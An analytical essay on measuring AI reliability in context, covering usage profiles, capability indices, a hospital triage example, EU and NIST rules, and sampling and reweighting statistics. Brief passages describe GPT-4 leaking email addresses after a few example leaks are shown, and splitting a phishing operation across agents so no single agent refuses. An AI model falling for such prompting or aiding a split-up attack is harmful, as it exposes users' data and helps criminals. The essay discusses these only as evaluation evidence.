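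The same person may become a different kind of user with practice. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told any participants the correct answers as they went along. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those studies (g = 0.12, against −0.17 in the rest), but the evidence is tentative, and none of the studies varied the feedback experimentally. The typical participant had a single session of about 30 tasks and no practice, far less experience than someone gets from using the same tool at work for a year.

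Anthropic's usage data also suggest that reliability depends partly on the user. The Decoder reported that experienced users of Claude had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newcomers', and about 4 points higher after controlling for task, model, use case and country. Some of this difference may be due to selection, because people who get poor results from a chatbot are likely to stop using it.

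Experienced users also ask more often for help revising manuscripts or managing code, while newcomers tend to ask for haikus and sports scores. Evaluators therefore can't measure the mix of tasks and the mix of users separately and multiply the two, and a usage profile needs to record which users bring which cases. If q(i, j) is the share of uses in which a user of type j brings a case of type i, and p(i, j) is the success rate for that pair, overall reliability per use is the sum of q(i, j) × p(i, j) over all pairs.

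### What can hold across contexts

Suppose System C succeeds on 99% of printed invoices and 90% of handwritten ones, beating A and B on both. C is then said to dominate A and B, meaning that it beats them under every possible mix of the two types. This is because its overall lead over each system is a weighted average of its leads on printed and handwritten invoices, which are both positive. An evaluator can therefore recommend C without knowing a firm's mix of invoices.

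A system's score on its worst kind of case also sets a floor for its overall score. System B can't fall below 85% on any mix of printed and handwritten invoices, and A can't fall below 60%, so a cautious buyer who doesn't know what the mix will be might choose B. The floor covers only the kinds of invoices that were tested, so it isn't guaranteed to hold if invoices arrive in an untested alphabet.

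Benchmark scores suggest that one AI system often dominates another. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which allows the Epoch Capabilities Index to put them all on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which models a system's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)). Here C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a positive slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

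If this formula were exactly right, the ranking of two models like A and B could never reverse, because the model with the higher C would do better on every benchmark. The formula fits fairly well. Ho and colleagues applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and it explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The estimated capabilities also correlated closely with METR's time horizons. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single component accounted for about half of the variance in benchmark scores.

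The same analysis found a smaller component that Epoch nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that the advantage in software engineering has persisted in recent models, though the mathematics gap may be narrowing. A general index is therefore a good guide for choosing between a current model and one several years old, but a programmer and a mathematician may have reason to choose differently between close competitors.

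It is also unclear why the scores rise together. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves everything, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work separately on every skill that customers want. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters for an unusual task, such as transcribing eighteenth-century ships' logs. A higher index suggests better transcriptions if the deep explanation is right, but it might not if the contingent one is, because developers may never have worked on ships' logs.

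Dominance also may not hold once people use the systems, because the benchmarks in the index test models without users. Suppose D is right 95% of the time on every kind of case and E 90%, but D's answers are long and technical. If users act correctly on 70% of D's right answers and 80% of E's, and never recover from a wrong one, they succeed 66.5% of the time with D and 72% with E. The floor drops too. If a system is right at least 85% of the time but users act correctly on only 70% of its right answers, the floor for their success rate is 59.5%. One system still dominates another if it does better for every combination of case and user, but showing this requires testing with users.

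Even a ranking that holds in every context doesn't show how often a model will fail. Epoch AI sets the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and calls the absolute values "meaningless by themselves". The GPT-5 mini configuration that scored 78% on one mathematics test and 19% on another has a single index value, 142. Converting that value into an expected success rate requires the difficulty and slope of a particular benchmark, so the estimate depends on context. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, similarly argues that benchmarks may rank models correctly without showing how much better one is than another. A buyer who needs 99% on handwritten invoices should reject A, B and C, even the one that ranks highest, because none of them reaches that level.

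### Safety as a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that, with a few exceptions, it is meaningless to ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Both were among the Princeton researchers who later developed the twelve reliability metrics.

Their main example is phishing. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks an employee to open an attachment looks the same whether the attachment is a project plan or malware. The model that writes the email has no access to the attachment, so it could avoid helping criminals only by refusing to write such emails for anyone. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites are therefore better defences. They make the same point about disinformation, since someone can ask a model for an accurate summary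 of the news and add misleading context afterwards.

This argument depends on the model lacking information, whereas the argument about reliability depends on variation between cases and users. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is mainly about misuse and that its point applies less strongly to accidents. They set aside overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they think studying models makes sense. The essay therefore gives little support to the claim that reliability depends on context.

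Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context, and O'Keefe accepts that some measures belong outside the model. O'Keefe's reply also concerns where to make improvements rather than where to measure them. A change to a model could make it safer in every context, just as C is better on every invoice, but we could not conclude from this that it is safe enough in any of them.

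Regulators approve aircraft and medicines for a stated range of contexts, before anyone knows who will fly or take them. An aircraft's flight manual limits its weight and speed, and a medicine is approved for particular uses and doses, with warnings about who should not take it. An operating envelope likewise states the range of contexts for which an AI system has been assessed. The approval of aircraft and medicines therefore does not show that reliability can be assessed apart from context.

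The phishing example also applies to fewer cases now than it did in 2024. An agent that researches the victim, writes the email and builds the fake login page has information about most of the attack, and could reasonably refuse to continue. An attacker could still get around this by splitting the work between several agents, so that each handles only a part that looks harmless.

### A calculator, a general assistant and an agent without a user

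A pocket calculator seems to be reliable regardless of context. It multiplies 4,317 by 926 as dependably as 7 by 8, and it works as well for a child as for an accountant. The argument that reliability cannot be assessed apart from context requires success rates that vary with the task or user, so its conclusion is false if it is meant to cover every machine.

Even a calculator is reliable only within limits. An eight-digit display can't show the product of 99,999 and 99,999, which has ten digits. Many simple models also give 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, because they carry out each step as the user enters it, while scientific models give 14. A user who doesn't know which kind they have will get wrong answers from a device that is working as designed. A single reliability figure can describe a calculator because its requirement is precise and people have found that it performs equally well throughout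 a known range. The same could become true of an AI system with a narrow task, but only testing across cases and users could show that.

When a general assistant has no stated purpose, nobody has defined what counts as failure. Its reliability therefore cannot be assessed until someone chooses a use for it.

The company that runs a general AI assistant could sample a month of real conversations and estimate what share of them gave users what they asked for. The result would measure reliability for that month's mix of users and tasks, and the company could use it to track its service. It would be less useful to someone who wants help only with tax returns, and it could change the next month even if the model did not. Success rates for separate kinds of task and user would be more informative, though no list could cover everything that people ask of a general assistant.

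The premise about users seems not to apply to an agent that works without one. Suppose an agent matches a company's payments to its bank statements every night. No user phrases a question badly or misreads an answer halfway through, so tests of the agent alone come much closer to its working conditions, and dominance and floors carry over better than they do for a chatbot. The Princeton metrics suit this kind of agent well.

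The operator then becomes the main human source of variation. Two companies can get different failure rates from the same agent, even with identical bank statements, if one writes clear instructions and gives the agent access to the right accounts while the other leaves out how to treat refunds. Pan and colleagues would require the operator to document any change to the agent's instructions, tools or workflow and retest the affected parts, since the earlier evidence may no longer apply. In most companies, the agent also still has a user, because someone reads the matched accounts a few hours later and acts on them.

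## Specifying the task, the operator, the user and the conditions

A reliability figure for the agent that matches payments means little unless it specifies whose bank statements, instructions and accounts it covers. Pan and colleagues propose a general rule that a claim about reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. They count unacceptable methods as failures along with wrong results, so an agent that matches every payment by opening accounts without permission has failed. Their envelope covers users, inputs, tools, the changes evaluators expect in any of these, and attempts at manipulation. The evidence should combine tests before release with monitoring afterwards.

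They apply the rule to self-driving cars that four companies tested in California. A failure is a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode, and the envelope is testing on public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. The evidence is 479 disengagements and the miles driven. A low disengagement rate wouldn't show that crashes were rare, because a car can crash without leaving autonomous mode, and it wouldn't show how the cars would perform in a Norwegian winter. Raw counts would rank the companies in a different order from rates per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but after Pan and colleagues allowed for the irregular timing of the disengagements, they could not distinguish the fall from no change.

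### One triage assistant, two specifications

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant for triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Nurses use it at the front desk of the emergency department, where level 1 means immediate treatment and level 5 means that the patient can wait. A year later, the hospital puts the same assistant on its website for patients at home. The two uses need different specifications:

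| Item | Nurses at the front desk | Patients at home |
|---|---|---|
| Task and required output | Suggest a level from 1 to 5 within 30 seconds, using the nurse's notes and measurements | Advise the patient to call an ambulance, come in today, see a family doctor or stay at home |
| Severe failure | A patient who belongs in level 1 or 2 ends up in level 3, 4 or 5 | A patient who needs emergency care does not seek it within an hour |
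| Lesser failure | Any other wrong level, or a late answer | A patient seeks more care than they need, or seeks non-urgent care too late |
| Operator and set-up | The hospital; one model version with fixed instructions, which can read patient records but not change them | The hospital; the same version with new instructions and no access to records |
| Users | Registered nurses with two hours' training, who each see up to 12 patients an hour | Untrained adults who write in any of four languages and may be in pain or frightened |
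| Surroundings | A noisy department, day and night, including flu season | A phone at home, perhaps with a poor connection and nobody to help |
| Period and unit of use | Each patient's triage, over six months | Each conversation and the 24 hours after it, over six months |
| Comparator | The same nurses with the current paper protocol | The hospital's phone line, a web search or no advice |

The required output changes most. At the desk, the assistant only has to suggest the right level, because the nurse makes the decision. At home, it has to persuade someone to act. "Possible cardiac event, seek evaluation" might be a good answer for a nurse but useless to a patient who doesn't realise that it means calling an ambulance now.

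A single failure rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose one version of the assistant makes 10 errors per 1,000 patients, each time sending someone with a heart attack to the waiting room. Another makes 40, each time moving someone with a sprained ankle up the queue. The first version is 99% reliable and the second 96%, but no hospital should prefer the first. The evaluators need to set a separate limit for each kind of failure before the test, when nobody knows which limits the assistant will meet. Checking a limit of one missed emergency per 1,000 patients would take thousands of cases.

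Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* how their auditing firm grades leaks of personal data. A model gets the worst severity rating if it reveals personal data from its training in 30% of trials. The threshold is 60% for data that a user typed into the conversation, because that user has some awareness of the exposure. The firm calls these thresholds a first calibration. Both would be far too lenient for a hospital, and the firm accepts that in regulated settings a single leak may deserve a higher rating regardless of how often leaks occur.

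The operator's choices can change the result even if the model stays the same. An instruction to choose the more urgent level when in doubt will reduce missed emergencies and lengthen the queue. Access to patient records also matters, because a patient who has bumped their head may need urgent attention if they take blood thinners. The assistant can find this in the record at the desk, but at home it has to ask or rely on the patient to mention it.

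The users' workload and training affect how many of the assistant's errors reach the patient. If the assistant rates 5% of emergencies as non-urgent and nurses on a quiet shift catch four in five of these errors, 1% of emergencies go unnoticed. If nurses on a busy shift catch only two in five, the figure is 3%. At home nobody catches the errors, and some patients will ignore good advice. If one in ten does so, 14.5% of emergencies go without prompt care: the 5% that the assistant misses, plus a tenth of the other 95%. The home figure would probably be higher in practice, because this calculation assumes that patients describe their symptoms as well as nurses do.

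The way the software presents its output is a less obvious influence. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe a hiring tool that ranks applicants. The tool can influence reviewers through its scores and by putting some applications at the top of the list, where busy staff look first. A triage screen that sorts patients by the assistant's suggested level could have the same effect on nurses, and testing the model without the screen would not measure that effect.

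A system's surroundings include people who try to make it misbehave. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published results in which a 2023 version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses from earlier in a conversation in 0% of trials when asked directly, 51% after testers showed it one example of such a leak, and 84% after three. The model is far out of date, but each figure is correct for its own conditions, and a supplier could have quoted only the 0%. The hospital might reasonably leave deliberate manipulation out of the specification for nurses, but not out of one for a public website.

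The period should end early if the supplier changes the model or the hospital changes the instructions. For patients at home, the evaluators also have to follow up after the conversation, which is expensive. If they count a use as finished when the assistant gives its advice, they will measure the quality of the advice but not whether patients got care in time.

The hospital can calculate the assistant's reliability without a comparator, but it needs one to decide whether the assistant is worth using. An assistant that gives the right advice 85% of the time may be worse than the hospital's phone line and much better than a web search. The comparator must also be tested under its normal conditions. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) describes an 11-month observation of managers piloting five AI tools at a large health care organisation.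 One tool looked for breast cancer in a single mammogram, and in its developers' tests it had beaten every radiologist. But the radiologists in those tests also had only that one image, whereas in practice they would compare several images, examine the patient and consider her age and family history.

### When experts dispute the right answer

The mammogram test also had flawed labels. The developers had asked a panel of radiologists to label each case from the same single image, so an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the panel, whether or not the patient had cancer. The accepted standard uses pathology results and the patient's health over the following years, which are costly to collect. When the managers discovered this, they decided to develop a new tool with better labels.

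Developers call the answers they treat as correct the "ground truth". Lebovitz and colleagues stress that developers often construct it and have a lot of freedom in how they do so. For a cancer tool, developers could use biopsies, the diagnosis in the patient's record or the majority view of a panel. In some fields no choice is clearly right. For instance, specialists have no agreed method for judging where a brain tumour ends. Lebovitz and colleagues studied only one organisation, so they can't say how common poor ground truth is, but several of the five tools did extremely badly in their pilots despite impressive published results.

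Urgency is harder to establish than cancer because no biopsy can confirm it. To evaluate the triage assistant, a panel of senior staff could assign an urgency level from the notes the nurse had at the desk. This is fair to the assistant, but the panel may overlook the same things the nurse did. Evaluators could instead use what happened to the patient, but good treatment distorts that evidence. Someone with a severe allergic reaction who gets an injection within two minutes may go home the same evening and look like a patient who could have waited. As a reasonable compromise, the panel could judge from the full record after the visit, including later test results.

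Errors in the answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose the only question is whether a patient is urgent, and the panel is wrong about a share e of patients. If a system is right with probability a, and its errors are unrelated to the panel's, its measured accuracy will be a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With a = 95% and e = 10%, this is 86%. A second system that copies the panel's answers, including its mistakes, would score 100% although it is right only 90% of the time, so a hospital choosing by measured accuracy would buy the worse system.

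The evaluators can partly address disagreement within the panel by reporting how often its members agreed and by marking the results against more than one answer key. If the nurses do better with the assistant than with the paper protocol under every plausible key, the hospital can choose between them without deciding which key is right. If the result depends on the key, the evaluation hasn't shown which is better. The evaluators can also ignore differences of one level from the key, since experts often differ by that much. But an assistant that put every patient one level too low would then get a perfect score, so the evaluators still need to count missed emergencies separately.

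### Specification in driving, medicine and law

Engineers who work on automated driving call an operating envelope the operational design domain. It covers the roads, speeds, weather and times of day for which they designed a system, so one system might be limited to motorways in dry weather and another to certain streets of one city. A car can check many of these conditions itself. If it detects heavy rain or the edge of its map, it can hand control to a driver or stop somewhere safe. A triage assistant has no equivalent sensor to detect that a patient is too confused to describe their symptoms. The concept also works best for roads and weather, so a hospital would need to add a good deal about its users.

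EU law relies on a product's intended purpose. Under the EU's medical device rules, this is the use that the manufacturer describes on the label and in the instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, defines it similarly but replaces the manufacturer with the "provider", usually the developer. Under Recital 74 of the Act, high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban, should be accurate enough for their intended purpose.

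According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. The Act doesn't set a minimum figure, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics in the instructions. Under the Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must also state the intended purpose, the circumstances that could affect accuracy, and the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and cover human oversight, expected lifetime and maintenance.

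This comes close to a full specification, but it is weaker on users. Under Article 13, providers must give performance figures, "when appropriate", for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. For the version at the front desk, those people are the patients. A provider could report accuracy separately for children and the elderly without mentioning that it had tested the assistant only with senior nurses on quiet shifts. A strict regulator might argue that the provider has to disclose the nurses' experience and workload anyway, because they are circumstances that affect accuracy.

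As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act's bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose models already apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to support the Act. It deals with quality management, so providers still have no official standard for measuring accuracy.

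The provider's description can determine which date applies. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page includes, among its examples of Annex III uses, systems that prioritise emergency patients without assessing or diagnosing them. If the provider describes its triage assistant that way, the requirements start in December 2027. If the provider says the assistant assesses symptoms, it is probably a medical device, and the later date is likely to apply. The trade association MedTech Europe notes that medical technologies remain subject to both the Act and the device rules. That could change under a separate Commission proposal, which the law firm Osborne Clarke says would stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices.

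NIST's framework is voluntary but focuses more on users. In its mapping step, which comes before measurement, organisations should document the types of users and their expectations, the setting, the tasks, the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output. They should also define and assess how proficient operators and practitioners must be. By the end of this step, they should know enough to decide initially whether to go ahead.

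In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for designing tests, introduced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Organisations start from their own objectives and assemble tests to fit them. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass, and NIST warns that a measure can stop being useful once people make it a target. Marks, a risk consultant, would ask what any evaluation left untested, and he worries that companies will turn the method into a checklist anyway.

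### How a narrow envelope can flatter a weak system

Under both EU laws, the company that sells a system also writes its intended purpose, so it has an incentive to leave out the cases that the system handles badly. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 patients who come to the emergency department are adults who speak the local language and have a single complaint. The triage assistant gets 98% of them right, but only 80% of the other 400. Its reliability for the whole department is 90.8%, but the company can accurately report 98% if the intended purpose leaves out those 400 patients.

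A narrow envelope can be honest and useful. A tool that handles 60% of patients well and leaves the rest to nurses could save a lot of time. The evaluators should report what share of actual patients falls inside the envelope, and test whether anyone can recognise those who fall outside it. If the nurses keep 300 of the 400 patients outside the envelope away from the assistant, the other 100 will still use it. The assistant then makes 12 errors on the 600 patients inside the envelope and 20 on the 100 outside it. With 32 errors in 700 uses, its reliability in practice is 95.4%. Its maker could blame the 20 errors on improper use, but the hospital would still have to deal with them.

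Evaluators can also overstate a system's reliability by accident if they set the envelope after seeing the results. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time for each of ten types of complaint, and the hospital tests it on 20 patients of each type. The assistant will score worse on some types than others by chance. If the hospital excludes the worst three, the assistant will score about 93% on average for the remaining seven, although it is no better at those than at the three excluded. The hospital can check for this by testing the assistant again on new patients within the reduced envelope.

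The definition of failure can also be too narrow. Counting a justified handover as a success is sensible in any one case, but an assistant that sent every patient straight to a doctor would never miss an emergency. The specification for nurses therefore counts unnecessary urgency as a lesser failure. The home version has the same problem, since telling everyone to call an ambulance would be safe for each patient only while there were enough ambulances.

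### General-purpose models

The specification describes a particular use of a model, and the organisation that chooses the use is in a good position to write it. Nobody can write one for every use of a general-purpose model, because people use it for thousands of tasks that its developer never thought of. But the hospital only needs a reliability figure for its own assistant, with its own instructions, nurses and patients.

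Holmes and colleagues propose a process for doing so called context specification. Their example is a publicly owned railway with 1,000 employees that wants to use AI to screen applicants for control room jobs. The process starts with the concerns of people at the company, such as whether the tool saves time or creates extra work for staff, and turns each concern into something evaluators can observe. The result is a short document that lists these observable things and what nobody knows yet. It also separates the questions the company can answer by testing the model from those it can answer only by watching people use it. Language models can help by going through policies and logs, but evaluators usually have to talk to staff to learn about time pressure and informal workarounds.

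The specification only needs to include conditions that could plausibly change the failure rate by enough to matter. For the triage assistant, it can leave out the colour of the waiting room unless there is some reason to think that the colour affects the results. If monitoring reveals a condition the evaluators missed, they can add it. The railway example illustrates this process but doesn't test whether it leads to better decisions. The process also takes skills that many organisations lack. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that many of those adopting AI have nobody dedicated to evaluating it and rely on whatever tests are available.

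The complaint is stronger when a company offers the public a chatbot for any purpose, because the company hasn't chosen a use to specify. It can still write separate specifications for the most common or most dangerous uses. Advice about symptoms would be an obvious candidate, and its specification would share much with the one for patients at home.

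## From test results to an estimate for a user population

Suppose the hospital tests the home version of its triage assistant on 200 written cases, and the assistant gives the right advice on 180. The 90% score applies to those 200 cases, but the hospital wants to know how the assistant will do when thousands of patients type in their own symptoms. To estimate that, the hospital has to treat the test cases as a sample and ask what they represent.

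### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes two meanings of a score like this. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on a fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions that could have been in the set.

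For the triage assistant, the best estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy is 90%, but the uncertainty differs. If the assistant gives the same answers on every run, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%. Its generalised accuracy has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way (at 95% confidence, as for all the margins below), because another 200 cases of the same sort would have produced a somewhat different score.

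The difference affects comparisons between models. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer could then truthfully say that its model beat a rival on the benchmark, although the data would not show which model is better at similar questions in general.

The NIST team tested 22 models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalised linear mixed models, a method similar to item-response theory. This method gives narrower margins of error than simple averages but needs more assumptions about the questions. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their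 results were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more from one question to another. Money for more testing would therefore be better spent on new questions for the table task and on repeated runs for the logic task.

Generalised accuracy still applies only to questions like those in the test. If the hospital's doctors wrote the 200 cases, it is the accuracy expected on other cases those doctors might write. Patients may have different complaints from those in the test cases and describe them less clearly.

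### Runs, wording, cases and users

Generalizability theory is a method from educational testing for estimating how far a score would hold under other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate text, treating runs, prompts and models as separate sources of variation. For a chatbot that serves the public, the main sources of variation are the run, the wording, the case and the user.

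In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem, to measure how the numbers of runs and problems affect the variance of a score. In their statistical model, this variance is (B + W/R)/N, where N is the number of problems, R is the number of runs per problem, B is the variance in success rates between problems, and W is the average variance between runs of the same problem. Adding problems reduces the whole variance, but adding runs reduces only the part that comes from W.

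For the typical model in the study, B was about 74% of the total of B and W. If such a model succeeds 70% of the time, the margins for its success rate on new problems are:

| Test | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 problems, one run each | ±9.0 points |
| 100 problems, five runs each | ±8.0 points |
| 100 problems, unlimited runs | ±7.7 points |
| 200 problems, one run each | ±6.4 points |

Doubling the number of problems is more effective than any number of repeated runs. Evaluators can easily miss this if they treat 100 problems with five runs each as 500 independent results, which gives a margin of ±4.0 points. The correct margin is about ±8 points for new problems and ±2 points for the same 100 problems. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about this size in their data. With the correct margins, they could not distinguish between the neighbours in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking.

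Repeating the runs helped only a little, partly because the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The study also used a low temperature. Repeated runs would help more with an agent whose results vary a lot on the same task.

Rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from existing benchmarks with typos, extra spaces, padding and paraphrases. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging change to the spelling or spacing of words lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. For some models, differences between versions of the same question accounted for up to half of the variation in whether answers were right. This is an upper limit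 because the researchers ran each version only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are about a year old.

Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty from runs, wording and cases by sampling more of each. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) contrasts these sources with the choice of model, temperature and scoring method, whose effects don't shrink as a test gets longer. If the hospital marks the advice with a program that is too lenient, 10,000 cases will produce a very precise overestimate. The hospital would have to mark the advice another way to discover the problem.

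### Many queries from few users

Several queries from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. Someone who leaves out important symptoms in one conversation will probably do so in the next. If each user contributes m queries and results from the same user have correlation ρ, the variance of the average result is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent queries.

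Suppose 100 users give ten queries each and ρ is 0.2. The factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 1,000 queries carry as much information as about 357 independent ones. If the success rate is 80%, the margin is ±4.1 points instead of ±2.5. However many queries these 100 users give, they can't provide more information than 100/0.2 = 500 independent queries. One query from each of 1,000 users would provide twice that maximum.

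The right value of ρ depends on what the evaluators measure. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), in which people rated messages from a language model, found that the correlation between ratings from the same person was 0.54 to 0.82 on most measures, but only 0.23 for empathy. These ratings are opinions, and people may differ less in how often they succeed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found no remaining variance in accuracy between participants once its statistical model included factors such as whether the chatbot's answer was correct. In the example above, the 1,000 queries would be equivalent to 1,000 independent queries at ρ = 0 but only 156 at ρ = 0.6. The hospital should therefore estimate ρ in a small pilot before deciding how many people to recruit.

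### When a test finds no failures

A test without failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For larger tests without failures, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n.

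A single failure raises the bound for 300 trials to about 1.6%, and the evaluators would need 473 trials with only one failure to bring it back to 1%. They should decide on the number of trials in advance so that they don't keep testing until the result looks good enough.

The bound is also weaker if the trials come from a few users. With ten conversations from each of 30 people and a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes from the same person, the 300 conversations give about as much information as 107 independent ones, so the bound is closer to 3%. This correction is rough, because a test without failures gives no information about how failures cluster.

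### Small groups and reweighting

The hospital's website serves patients in four languages. Suppose 5% of patients write in the least common one. A random sample would need about 6,000 patients to include 300 from this group on average, and about 6,600 to be 95% sure of including at least that many.

Recruiting 300 people for each language, or 1,200 in total, costs less. The test group then no longer has the same mix of languages as the hospital's patients, so the evaluators have to reweight the results by each language's share in the usage profile.

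| Language | Share of test users | Share of actual users | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 25% | 70% | 92% |
| Second | 25% | 15% | 88% |
| Third | 25% | 10% | 85% |
| Least common | 25% | 5% | 60% |

The simple average for the test users is 81.3%, but the estimate for the hospital's patients is 0.70 × 92 + 0.15 × 88 + 0.10 × 85 + 0.05 × 60 = 89.1%. Its margin is ±2.3 points, slightly wider than the ±1.8 points a random sample of 1,200 would give. But the margin for the smallest group is ±5.5 points, compared with ±12 points for a random sample, which would include only about 60 of the group's members.

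The 89.1% is a good estimate of the average, but it doesn't show that four in ten patients in the smallest group don't get the right result. Even if the assistant failed everyone in that group, the average would still be 86.1%. A hospital should set a minimum for each group as well as for the average, because otherwise it could approve an assistant that is useless to one patient in twenty.

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on tasks in simulated phone apps, such as email and a calendar, in English and ten other languages. All seven did worse outside English, and results were especially poor in Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages when one success in three runs was enough. When all three runs had to succeed, the gap grew from 9.1 to 17.5 percentage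 points. If one in ten users of the Claude agent wrote in another language, its average by the more lenient measure would be 81.8%, only 0.9 points below the English figure.

No human users took part. The tasks were machine translations, and faulty translations caused some of the gap. Among the tasks that Claude always solved in English and never in the other language, translation errors seemed to cause about 55% of the gap, but those tasks were not typical. After weighting each type of failure by how often it occurred, the researchers attributed 34.5% of the gap to translation errors, 55.4% to the agent's own mistakes, and the rest to the marking.

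### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that the test users in each group succeed as often as the actual users in that group. If the hospital has tested nobody in the least common language, it has no success rate to weight for that group, but it can still put limits on the average. The other three groups contribute 86.1 points, so the average must be between 86.1%, if the assistant always fails the untested group, and 91.1%, if it never does. That range may be precise enough for a budget, but it doesn't show how often the assistant will succeed for the untested group.

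A correction measured on one system may be wrong for another. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same medical questions in English and Hausa. Fluent speakers scored each answer from 2 for correct to −1 for harmful. The average score of five small models that can run on local hardware fell from 1.57 in English to −0.03 in Hausa, while a leading commercial model's fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. An evaluator who applied the commercial model's drop to the small models would have greatly overestimated their scores in Hausa. The study had only 128 responses, and a second rater gave the small models an average of 0.18 in Hausa, but both raters found a large gap between them and the commercial model.

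Reweighting also fails when users differ in ways that the evaluators haven't recorded. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people asked a customer service agent to change or return orders. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

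If a shop tested this agent on equal numbers of both groups without recording dialect, it would measure a success rate of 45%. The actual rate would be 49.5% if nine in ten of its customers spoke Standard American English, and 40.5% if nine in ten spoke the other dialect. Reweighting by age, education and experience with AI could leave most of this error in place. The success rates are out of date because the agent used GPT-4o, which is now old, but the same problem could arise with any difference between users that affects success.

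The lowest rate in the study, 33.4%, was for speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over. The group had 22 people, each supposed to complete four tasks. If results from the same user had a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error would be about ±12 points. The evidence that a gap exists between dialects at that age is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

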